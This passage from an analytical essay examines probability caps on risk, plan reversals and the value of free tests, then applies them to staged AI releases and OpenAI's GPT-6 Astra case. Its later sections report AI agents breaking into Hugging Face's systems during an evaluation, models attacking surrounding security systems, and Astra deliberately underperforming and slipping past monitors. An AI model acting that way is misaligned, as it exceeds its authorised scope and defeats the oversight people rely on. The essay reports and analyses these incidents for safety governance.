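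A single allowance for both shots gives a consistent answer. After a first shot with a 4% risk, the remaining allowance is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, so the marksman may not take the second shot. But then the ten people on the second skier's path die because of the order in which the skiers appeared. Two marksmen, each with their own cap, could have saved everyone. The consequence is worse if the marksman learns after the first shot that the skier was innocent. If the cap limits the probability of killing at least one innocent person, the first shot has already broken it, and the allowance for the second shot rises to 1.

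Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reject adding the two risks together. They argue that constraints protect individual people, so each skier has a claim against being shot if the chance of innocence is too high, but the pair has no further claim, and the marksman may shoot both. On this view, a cap should cover all the risks to one person but should not combine risks to different people. The drawback is that a policy exposing each of 1,000 people to a 4% risk satisfies every individual cap, although it can be expected to harm 40 of them. A public authority would have reason to care about that total.

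The problem of combining risks also arises over time. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* describes a society that can improve its future happiness by running a small risk each week that a child will be tortured. Each week's risk is below the permitted threshold, but the cumulative risk eventually exceeds it. With a weekly risk of 0.1% and a threshold of 5%, this happens in the fifty-second week.

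Lee-Stronach proves that the difficulty affects every theory that judges a risky act by its own features alone. No such theory can give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to break the prohibition, and also treat morally equivalent acts alike. The permitted risks can always accumulate until together they match a forbidden one. A carried allowance avoids this result because the risk it permits in the fifty-second week depends partly on the fifty-one weeks before it. But if a society starts a new allowance every January, the same difficulty arises across years instead of weeks. Two consecutive years, each with a cap of 5%, together permit a risk of 9.75%.

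The allowance cannot be carried forward forever unless the risks shrink fast enough, for example by halving each year. Schmid and colleagues point out that under mild assumptions a system that runs forever is certain to leave its safe region at some point, so any joint cap below 100% would be impossible to meet. Fixed periods have another weakness. An unused allowance expires when its period ends, so a decision-maker who cares only about the objective will look for ways to use it up before then.

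The most defensible way to group acts is by what the cap is meant to protect. If it protects a particular person, it should cover all the risks to that person. If it protects something that people can lose only once, such as a fish stock, the cap should cover every threat to that thing, whoever is responsible and however long the threats continue. If the concern is the total number of harms, a cap on the probability of at least one harm is the wrong tool. Over 1,000 journeys with a 4% risk each, the coach company is practically certain to have at least one late arrival, so its limit makes sense only as a limit on the proportion of late journeys.

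### Whether the reversal is gone

This repair removes the reversal, by the definition of time inconsistency. A decision-maker who re-solves the problem with the remaining allowance gets the original plan or an equally good one. The overall risk stays within the initial cap, whereas re-applying Haviv's limit at y exceeds that cap. Free information also no longer has negative value, whatever the initial cap.

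The later calculation agrees with the plan, but it does not independently check whether the plan is still a good idea. Chow and Pavone calculate the new allowance by adding the change in the plan's own risk to the old allowance. In the release example, the developer plans to release regardless of what the perfect test shows. When the test finds a fault, the risk under this plan rises from 5% to 100%, so the allowance also rises from 5% to 100%. An allowance calculated this way can never rule out the plan, because it rises whenever the plan's risk does.

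In this respect, the repair is resolute choice with the commitment written down as a number. The number is still useful, because a driver who knows the limit is 25% can judge a newly opened road without knowing how the company set the limit, and an inspector can check the driver's choice against it. But the planner can assign allowances only to events that the model includes, so if something unforeseen happens, the decision-maker has no allowance to use and has to decide again what the cap was for.

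The repair also does not answer Shapiro's objection, because the allowance still depends on the probability of traffic that the driver knows did not occur. If busy traffic had been 30% likely, the allowance would have been 0.05/0.3, or 16.7%. A company with a yearly total to meet has a reason to accept this, but a developer who thinks it is wrong to release a system after finding a fault still has no reason to change their mind, because an allowance of 100% is the same permission they objected to.

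## Rules that avoid the reversal, and what they give up

A developer who thinks it is wrong to release systems known to be faulty needs a rule other than the remaining allowance, and four other replacements for the initial cap have support in the literature. In the release example, only one of the four prevents plan reversals, never gives a free test negative value and guarantees a bound on risk. That rule bans any possibility of harm, so it also blocks nearly every release.

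### A limit met today must still be met tomorrow

Osogami and Morimura give two conditions that together ensure that solving a problem again never overturns the plan. One is that the objective must rank one plan above another today if the first is certain to look at least as good tomorrow and may look better. Expected value meets this condition, but variance does not.

The other condition is that a policy satisfying the constraint today must still satisfy it tomorrow, whatever the decision-maker learns in between. Osogami and Morimura prove that any constraint without this property causes a reversal under at least one objective.

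A cap between 0% and 100% fails the second condition. For example, the policy "release whatever the perfect test shows" meets a 5% cap before the test and breaks it if the test finds a fault. The planner can repair the constraint either by including all the later checks from the start or by limiting something that new information cannot make worse, such as the largest loss still possible.

Both conditions take the flow of evidence as given. They determine whether a decision-maker will keep to a plan, but not whether that person would want the evidence. A rule can therefore meet both conditions and still give information negative value.

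### A re-applied cap that the planner foresees

Osogami and Morimura avoid the reversal in their journey problem by requiring the limit to hold in every situation the traveller might reach. At A, this already rules out the plan to take the straight road in busy traffic, so the traveller goes via B and expects to take 72 minutes, as the sophisticated traveller did.

In the release example, foresight removes the reversal but leaves the EVPI at −5, so the developer refuses the perfect test and releases untested.

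*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), which deals with agents that cannot observe their situation directly, describes a robot with the same problem. A rover has to cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause wheel damage of 10. The limit on expected damage is 5. After the rover's first move, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports on tunnel A. A report of rocks raises the expected damage there to 8, and a clear report lowers it to 2.

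These two figures average to 5, so under an initial limit the best policy is to drive through tunnel A even after a report of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their simplified version of the problem, this policy has an expected reward of 12, compared with 10 for choosing B from the start. A rover that re-applies the limit after the report switches to B when the report is bad, and its expected reward falls below 10. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have chosen B at the start.

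Their remedy is to impose a limit after every possible history and to deduct the expected cost of the actions already taken. Without discounting, a rover with a limit of 5 that has already incurred an expected damage of 2 may incur only 3 more. Bad news never raises this limit, whereas the coach drivers' remaining allowance rose from 5% to 25% when they met busy traffic.

Ho and colleagues prove that the best policies then obey Bellman's principle and never need to choose actions at random. Randomizing doesn't help because the limit applies to whichever action is selected. On a set of benchmark problems, they report rewards competitive with those under the initial limit.

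The same figures also imply that the rover would do better with its sensor off, provided the reward for driving through tunnel A does not depend on having seen the report. Without the sensor, it can drive through A with an expected damage of exactly 5 and an expected reward of 12. With the sensor on, its highest expected reward under the new limits is 10. The free report therefore has a value of −2, even though the planner has made no mistake and will never reverse a plan.

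The foreseen cap does keep the risk at or below 5%, given whatever evidence the developer holds. But the developer decides how much evidence to gather. Skipping the perfect test leaves a 5% chance of harm, which running the test would have reduced to zero.

### Limits that hold in every outcome

The other repair limits the worst outcome that remains possible. New information can rule outcomes out but cannot add new ones, so the worst possible outcome never gets worse. Osogami and Morimura give this as a simple example of a constraint that meets their condition. In 1989, Keith Ross and Ravi Varadarajan studied limits that must hold on every path of a Markov decision process. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that such limits avoid the reversal he had found.

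On the journey from A to C, such a limit adds little time. If no journey may take longer than 150 minutes, the traveller goes via B and expects to take 72 minutes, which is 0.8 minutes more than with the best plan under the 5% cap.

For a harm that either happens or does not, the rule amounts to a cap of zero. An overall risk of zero is an average of conditional risks, none of which can be negative, so every result that can occur must also leave a risk of zero. The best value the developer can get is then

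v(0) = 100, and v(p) = 0 for every p above 0.

This curve is convex because its only drop is at the end of the range, so information can never have negative value. Without a test, the developer has to withhold a system with a 5% risk and gets 0. With a perfect test, the developer releases the 95% of systems that are sound, so the EVPI is +95.

Under the re-applied 5% cap, the test that certifies one system in a hundred as sound lowered the objective from 100 to 1. Under zero tolerance, the same test raises the objective from 0 to 1. A developer with the test achieves 1 under either rule, so the test is valuable under zero tolerance only because that rule reduces what the developer can achieve without it from 100 to 0.

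Most real tests leave some doubt, so they are worth nothing under this rule. The imperfect test described at the beginning leaves a risk of about 1% after a pass, which still rules out release. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits overly conservative for agents that are uncertain about their situation. Piunovskiy (2006) says in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* that problems with such limits often have no permitted strategy. Haviv's example would have none if its 12.5% limit had to hold on every path, because runs that enter chain 1 always exceed it.

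Limits of this kind work better for budgets. Piunovskiy considers a server that can work at normal speed or, for a fixed extra cost, at a higher speed that is more likely to finish the current job. Any customer who arrives while the server is busy leaves, which incurs a penalty. The total spent on fast work must never exceed a budget. Piunovskiy adds the amount spent so far to the state and makes the penalty for overspending infinite, after which Bellman's method works as usual. The best policy is to work fast whenever there is a job, until the budget cannot cover another fast period. The server's operator can keep to the limit because they know what each action costs before taking it, whereas a developer deciding on a release does not know whether it will cause harm.

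### Budgets with a permitted chance of overspending

Piunovskiy notes that his problem has a chance constraint with a required probability of 1. If the required probability is lower, tracking the remaining budget alone is no longer enough to keep later decisions in line with the plan. He describes 2004 work by Chen and Blankenship that tracks both the remaining budget and the probability with which the decision-maker must stay within it.

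*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses part of this bookkeeping. The total cost of a run must stay below a threshold with at least a stated probability. The learner estimates from samples how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It then works backwards to find the chance of exceeding the threshold from each state and remaining budget, using the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with the samples. Any policy that meets the constraint under these probabilities will, with high probability, also meet it under the true ones.

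The closer to the cap a learner operates, the more samples it needs. Lu and Yi compare the learned policy with the best one that stays below the cap by a margin ρ. The number of samples needed to certify safety grows in proportion to 1/ρ², so halving the margin quadruples it. They prove that no method that learns from such samples can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their upper bound on the number of samples assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a solver for the planning problem is available.

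Their method guarantees a bound on risk, but the permitted probability is an initial cap. The state records how much more cost the run may incur, but not how much of the permitted probability remains. A learner that solved the problem again partway through, using the original probability, could therefore still reverse its plan.

### Nested risk measures

Another proposal keeps some tolerance for harm but changes how the planner measures risk. Two examples from Chow and Pavone show that merely swapping one measure for another does not help.

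In the first, the constraint limits the variance of total cost. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. Under one policy, the second stage always costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. Under another, the second stage costs 20 if the first cost 0, and 10 if the first cost 10, so the total is always 20 and its variance is zero. If the limit on variance is below 25, only the second policy is permitted, and the planner has to waste 10 whenever the first stage costs 0. But no uncertainty is left at that point, so a planner who solves the problem again will reverse the plan and choose the second stage that costs 10.

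The second example uses the average value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst x% of cases. It is closely related to the probability cap, which limits how often losses exceed some level, but it also accounts for the size of those losses. Chow and Pavone describe a policy that breaks a limit on this measure at the start but would meet the same limit in every situation that could arise at the next stage.

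The effect appears in a simple example with two equally likely situations. In the first, the cost is certain to be 0. In the second, it is 2, −2 or −2 with equal probability, where a negative cost is a saving. The average cost over the worst two-thirds of cases must not exceed zero. This average is 0 in the first situation and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 in the second. Before the planner knows which situation holds, there are six equally likely cases, and the worst four cost 2, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The planner therefore has to reject a policy at the start that would be acceptable in either situation.

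Andrzej Ruszczyński gave a general method for avoiding such contradictions in 2010. The planner applies a one-step risk measure to the last stage, adds the cost of the stage before, applies a one-step measure to the total, and continues back to the start. In the notation of Chow and Pavone, where Z is the cost of a stage and each ρ on the right is a one-step measure,

total risk = Z₀ + ρ₀( Z₁ + ρ₁( Z₂ + … ) ).

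Each one-step measure must meet certain conditions, including that a plan that costs less in every case may not count as riskier, which excludes variance. In the example with six cases, the nested measure is 0 in both situations and therefore 0 at the start, so the planner accepts the policy.

Nesting makes the measure consistent, but a fixed limit on a consistent measure can still cause a reversal. Probability is the simplest example. It is already nested, because the overall risk is the average of the risks after each result. The entropic measure in the journey example is nested too, and the traveller still reversed the plan. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, solve problems with nested constraints by dynamic programming. Their planner avoids the reversal by carrying a changing limit forward, as with a remaining allowance.

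Nested measures can also create a new problem with information, as the release example shows. Suppose harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, and the one-step measure is the average over the worst 20% of cases. An untested release causes harm in 5% of cases, all of which are among the worst 20%, so its measure is 5/20 = 0.25. With no test, a limit of 0.25 is the same as a 5% cap.

Now suppose the developer first runs the imperfect test and plans to release whatever it shows. After a flag, the chance of harm is about 30%, so every case in the worst fifth is harmful and the measure is 1. After a pass, it is about 0.06. Flagged systems make up 13.5% of the total, so from the start the worst fifth consists of these and another 6.5% that passed. The nested measure is

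(13.5 × 1 + 6.5 × 0.06)/20 ≈ 0.69.

This plan causes harm just as often as an untested release, but its measured risk is almost three times as high. The developer therefore has to withhold flagged systems, and the objective falls to 86.5 if the developer cannot randomize. The test is then worth −13.5, even though the developer checks the limit only once. The usual proof fails because testing and then ignoring the result no longer has the same measured risk as not testing.

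A perfect test does not have this effect. If the developer releases regardless of the result, the measure is 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives 0.25 again. The EVPI is zero, but only because the developer may still release despite a known fault. The bound on risk also becomes slightly weaker, since with one test before the release, a limit of 0.25 can allow a probability of harm of up to about 5.3%.

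### A fixed price on harm

The fourth replacement drops the limit and subtracts a fixed price λ for each harm. With a 5% chance of a fault, releasing without a test is worth 100 − 0.05λ and withholding is worth 0. With a perfect test, the developer gets 95 from the sound systems and releases a faulty one only if λ is below 100. The two scores are

without a test: max(100 − 0.05λ, 0)

with a perfect test: 95 + 0.05 × max(100 − λ, 0).

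Subtracting the first from the second gives

EVPI = 0 if λ ≤ 100,

EVPI = 0.05(λ − 100) if 100 ≤ λ ≤ 2,000,

EVPI = 95 if λ ≥ 2,000.

At a price λ below 100, the developer would release even a system known to be faulty, so the test changes nothing. Between 100 and 2,000, the developer would release an untested system but withhold one known to be faulty. The test then prevents a harm in 5% of cases, each time saving λ but forgoing a release worth 100. Above 2,000, the developer would not release an untested system, and the test lets it release the sound ones. The EVPI then equals the +95 found under zero tolerance, which works like an infinite price.

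The value is never negative at any price, and the same holds for imperfect tests, because the developer is maximising an ordinary expected utility.

A fixed penalty also prevents reversals. In the journey example, suppose the traveller adds a penalty of λ minutes to any journey longer than 150 minutes. Going via B′ and taking the straight road in busy traffic then has an expected total of 71.2 + 0.04λ minutes, compared with 72 via B, so the traveller sets out for B′ only if λ is below 20. In busy traffic at B′, the expected total is 96 + 0.2λ minutes by the straight road and 125 by the detour, so the traveller takes the detour only if λ is above 145. No single value of λ meets both conditions, so the traveller never sets out for B′ planning to take the straight road and then switches to the detour.

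But the price does not cap risk. At a price of 1,000, releasing a system with a benefit of 100 and an 8% risk is worth 100 − 80 = 20, so the developer releases it. More generally, the developer accepts any risk below the benefit divided by the price λ. To guarantee that no release has a risk above 5%, the price must be at least 20 times the largest benefit that any release could bring. A regulator who cannot estimate that benefit in advance cannot set a price that guarantees the 5% limit.

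### A price fitted to the cap

A planner can set the penalty so that the best policy meets the cap. This works for a single decision, but the reversal returns if the planner recalculates the penalty at each stage.

Haviv's example shows why. At y, choosing b instead of a brings $10 more per period and 5 percentage points more time in bad states. When planning from x, the planner must choose a at y to stay within the 12.5% limit, and any price above $2 per percentage point leads to that choice. Once the planner reaches y, both actions are within 12.5%, so the limit has no effect, the fitted price is zero, and the planner switches to b.

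Carpentier and colleagues (2022) explain that the fitted penalty for missing the target depends on both the starting state and the required probability. In their example, a dam manager sells electricity over 12 periods and must have a 90% chance of finishing with at least 10 units of water. The dam starts with 10 units and can hold 20. An algorithm raises the penalty when the probability of meeting the target is too low and lowers it when the probability is too high. The penalty settles at 62.405 after about ten rounds, and the resulting policy meets the target in 90.3% of 10,000 simulated runs.

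If the manager has only 5 units of water in period 3 and follows the same policy from there, the probability is 83.3% and the expected revenue is 92.04. Carpentier and colleagues also solve the problem with the required probability as part of the state. When they require 90% from the same position, the simulated probability is 90.2% and the revenue is 87.71. Requiring 90% again after a dry start lowers revenue by about 4.3 and requires a different plan.

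The 90% requirement applies to the average over all runs from the start, so the figure of 83.3% does not mean that the original policy has failed. A manager who refits the price after a dry start is re-applying the cap, even if the cap does not appear in the calculation. The price has to stay fixed to avoid the reversal, so it needs a justification other than the cap, such as an estimate of the damage.

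### Combining a price with a cap

One compromise is to charge for harm and also impose a cap. Suppose the price is 1,000 and the developer foresees that a 5% cap will be re-applied. Releasing untested is worth 50 and the EVPI is +45, as under the price alone. The developer has a reason to run the test, the plan is consistent, and no release has a known risk above 5%.

Weak tests are still a problem. If the developer runs the test that certifies one system in a hundred, the cap again makes it withhold all the others, and the score falls from 50 to 1. The test is free, but its value is −49. It would have been zero under the price alone.

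Raising the risk penalty λ does not give a better compromise, because in this example a cap either makes no difference to release decisions or gives some free test negative value. Just below the cap a release is worth 100 − 0.05λ, and just above it the developer gets nothing. If λ is below 2,000, the score drops at the cap, so its graph is not convex and some test has negative value for a developer whose estimated risk is at or near the cap. At 2,000 the drop disappears, but a developer facing that penalty would refuse any risk above 5% even without a cap.

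The table applies each rule to the release example with a 5% chance of a fault. The last column covers systems that a perfect test has found faulty.

| Rule | Plan reversal | EVPI | Can a free test have negative value? | Ceiling on the probability of harm | May release a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cap of 5%, remaining allowance carried forward | No | 0 | No | 5%, averaged over the evidence | Yes |
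| Cap of 5%, re-applied without foresight | Yes | −5 | Yes | 5% | No |
| Cap of 5%, re-applied and foreseen | No | −5 | Yes | 5% on any evidence | No |
| No possibility of harm | No | +95 | No | 0% | No |
| Nested measure, limit carried forward | No | 0 | Yes | About 5.3%, averaged over the evidence | Yes |
| Fixed price of 1,000 | No | +45 | No | None | No |
| Price of 1,000 and a foreseen cap of 5% | No | +45 | Yes | 5% on any evidence | No |

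## Staged AI release under a risk cap

AI developers usually release a powerful model in stages. Researchers train and test it, other staff then use it for ordinary work, and customers get it last, sometimes without its riskiest functions. Each stage brings new evidence about how dangerous the model is. A developer under a probability cap would therefore have to decide whether to check the cap once or at every stage. However, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish rules that contain no such cap.

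### Thresholds for what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

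OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges from all the available evidence whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

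OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, comes closer to a cap. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and that it does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This rule has the form of a probability cap, but OpenAI gives no value for α. To decide what is acceptable, it returns to capability tiers and adds a safety margin.

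Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. They may add probability estimates, but the Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each company chooses its own.

Anthropic once had a similar cap with no numerical limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The current version (2026) recommends that every developer of a sufficiently capable model make a "strong argument" that it will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

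Weighing benefits against risks is closer to assigning harm a weight than to capping its probability. If that weight is fixed, as shown earlier, the developer never needs to reverse a plan, and free evidence never has negative value. But Anthropic has not stated a weight either. If a developer chooses the weight only after seeing the evidence, it is no longer fixed, and the developer can again need to reverse its plan.

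In 2024, the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk, such as how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of an attack that causes a given amount of damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to choose risk thresholds first, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published revised capability thresholds, but not the probabilities that would justify where they are set.

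A low probability of failure is hard to demonstrate because it takes many trials. If a developer runs n independent trials without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result holds only if the trials resemble real use. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in safety tests than in practice, among the problems it is still researching.

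Capability thresholds have also been hard to apply. In explaining why it rewrote its policy that February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

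The theory still applies to these rules, even though they set no numerical cap. A developer who may release a model only while the evidence shows that it is safe enough faces the same problem as one under a re-applied cap, because a new result can remove an option that was previously open. The effect of a test also depends on what the developer assumes beforehand. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. Testing such a model can only help its release, as when the starting risk is above the cap, whereas testing a model presumed safe can only hinder it.

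### An invented release

The following figures are invented. A developer caps the probability of a catastrophe at 1%. Wide release of a new model would bring 100 units of benefit and a 0.8% risk of catastrophe. An evaluation has a 20% chance of raising an alarm. The risk of wide release is 2% if it does and 0.5% if it does not. The average is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%, which matches the risk before the evaluation.

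Releasing the AI regardless of the evaluation result has an overall risk of 0.8%, which meets the initial cap. But an alarm raises the risk to 2%, so if the developer re-applies the cap at that point, it must cancel the release.

Suppose the developer could also respond to an alarm by offering the model only to a small group of vetted users, with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 0.6%.

| Policy | Expected benefit | Probability of catastrophe |
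|---|---|---|
| Release widely without evaluating | 100 | 0.8% |
| Evaluate, then release widely whatever the result | 100 | 0.8% |
| Evaluate, withhold after an alarm | 80 | 0.4% |
| Evaluate, restrict after an alarm | 88 | 0.52% |

Withholding after an alarm gives up 20 units of expected benefit and removes 0.4 percentage points of risk. This is worthwhile if a catastrophe is worse than the loss of 20/0.004 = 5,000 units, which is fifty times the whole benefit of the release. If a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage, which is within the range OpenAI counts as severe, withholding after an alarm is worthwhile for any release worth less than $10 billion.

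A capped developer who counted only the benefit would still value the evaluation at −20. Suppose a second developer has no cap but subtracts 10,000 units for each catastrophe. Releasing without the evaluation is worth 100 − 80 = 20 to this developer. With the evaluation, the developer releases only if there is no alarm, which is worth 0.8 × (100 − 50) = 40. Both developers would withhold the model after an alarm and release it otherwise, but the evaluation is worth −20 to the first and +20 to the second.

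The two developers treat the restricted version differently. The capped developer can release it because its risk is only 0.6%, and doing so cuts that developer's loss from 20 to 12. The second developer counts a catastrophe as 10,000 units of harm, so it values the restricted version at 40 − 60 = −20 and withholds the model altogether. The cap stays at 1% even though the restricted version has a smaller benefit. Restriction is the best response to an alarm only if a catastrophe counts as between about 4,300 and 6,700 units of harm. Wide release is better below that range, and releasing nothing is better above it.

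### Ten releases under a cap of 1%

A developer rarely stops at one model. Suppose it releases ten in succession and each has a 1% risk, given that none of the earlier ones has caused a catastrophe. Every release meets the cap, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The developer could instead apply one cap of 1% to the whole programme and carry the remaining risk allowance forward, which is a much stricter rule. If the first stage has a risk of 0.3%, surviving it leaves an allowance of 0.70%. Dividing the cap evenly among ten releases would give each about 0.1%. The invented model's wide release would use 0.8% and leave only 0.20%, so the developer could not release a second model of the same kind even if the evaluation raised no alarm.

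The total risk reaches 9.6% only if every release uses its full 1%. Suppose instead that the only risk is a 1% chance that all ten models share a hidden flaw, which would cause a catastrophe at the first release. The total risk is then 1%, because surviving the first release shows that the flaw is absent. Experience can therefore lower the risk of later releases. But a developer who resets the cap for each release may respond by releasing riskier models, since the rule still allows a 1% risk each time.

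Resetting can also happen within the release of a single model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. If each stage were allowed a fresh 1% risk, the total risk across all three could reach 2.97%.

New models also arrive quickly. OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Nine weeks later, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it gave a small group of vetted customers a second, built to find and exploit security flaws. At that pace a company would release about six such models a year, and a risk of 1% each would add up to 5.9%. (The calculation leaves out the protection such models can bring. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find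 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes.)

Anthropic's Risk Reports suggest a better way to group releases. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that only its staff use, and assesses the overall risk. A cap attached to such a report would stop a company from splitting one large risk into many small ones, but the cap would still reset with every report, two to four times a year.

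The same problem arises between companies. If five developers each keep to a 1% cap, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe can reach 4.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that take rivals into account, but these could loosen the companies' own limits. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger others have already created, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the Risk Report.

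These exceptions make sense for each company considered alone. If a company faces a 5% risk that it cannot influence, refusing to add 0.1 percentage points protects people very little. But every company can reason this way about the others, and their small additions make up the total. To cap the total, someone would have to divide one allowance among the companies, which no developer can do alone. Anthropic accepts that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all the relevant developers.

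### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, which OpenAI was developing at the time, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The Preparedness Framework already required OpenAI to "halt further development" in this case until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that point.

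OpenAI introduced stricter controls, paused the internal activities that did not yet meet them, and let the others continue under closer monitoring. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra. The new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also said that it would revise the framework, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewriting had begun.

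The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Two days later it released the model widely, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

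OpenAI's published plan was to stop if a model reached the Critical level, strengthen its safeguards and then decide whether they were sufficient. The delay and the restricted release are best read as OpenAI mostly following this plan. They would be a plan reversal only if OpenAI had earlier planned to release a Critical model without delay and then abandoned that plan.

The first of two reservations is that OpenAI halted only some of Astra's development, while the framework called for a halt to further development and mentioned no exceptions. OpenAI could reply that by 7 August it had chosen stricter controls and was pausing everything that fell short of them. But on 18 August it wrote that it had defined and begun to implement stronger security requirements "over the subsequent weeks", so at least some of those requirements came after the work they were supposed to govern.

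Second, the framework did not specify what a Critical standard would require, so the policy was incomplete. OpenAI had an action for the days immediately after the alarm but no test for when to start again. A later decision about when to restart would therefore not reverse an earlier plan.

A company that writes the test after the alarm already knows a lot about what its model can pass, so it could choose a test the model will pass. A remaining allowance that rises whenever the plan's own risk rises has the same problem, because it can never rule the plan out. In Astra's case, the new standard delayed training for weeks and used a large amount of computing power. This is evidence that the standard was more than a formality, but it does not show that it was strict enough.

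To show that Astra was safe enough, OpenAI mostly compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where users tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Without the safeguards it has in normal use, Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

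These are large improvements, but relative failure rates don't give the probability of harm. Astra let through 8.5% of the forbidden requests and Sol 41%, so Astra failed about a fifth as often. But Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting flaws. If each of its failures did more than about 4.8 times as much expected harm as one of Sol's, Astra would be more dangerous on this measure. The calculation ignores other layers of protection, such as filters and monitoring, which both companies' rules rely on. It does show why nobody can determine from the published results whether Astra meets a 1% cap.

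OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it broke fewer safety rules overall. The company had to judge how to combine the good and bad evidence, and a numerical cap would have required it to state how much each piece changed the estimated risk.

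### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the next version's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI confirms that it held the model back and gives this as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards.

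OpenAI's existing policy already provided for a delay after a bad test result, though this case looks more like a reversal because the result overturned a planned release. A developer who announces an October release usually means "in October, if the tests go well", and OpenAI had published a rule of this kind. Its framework forbids releasing High and Critical models until their safeguards are good enough. About three weeks before the report, *Path to Astra* had also called for a "very high standard for alignment" in models with such abilities and "a willingness to slow down".

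This would be a true reversal if OpenAI had decided in advance to accept this kind of test result and then changed its mind on seeing it. Outsiders cannot settle that completely from the public record. OpenAI has published no pass mark for staying within authorised scope, so they cannot tell whether the model failed an existing test or the company tightened the test afterwards. OpenAI has raised its standards for every stage of development since the incident at Hugging Face. A tighter standard can be an improvement, but applying it to a model that would have met the old one is still a change of plan.

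OpenAI has since added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the company wrote down before each test what result would defeat the argument, whether or not that result was a probability, a later reader could tell a planned contingency from a reversal.

### The pledge to pause

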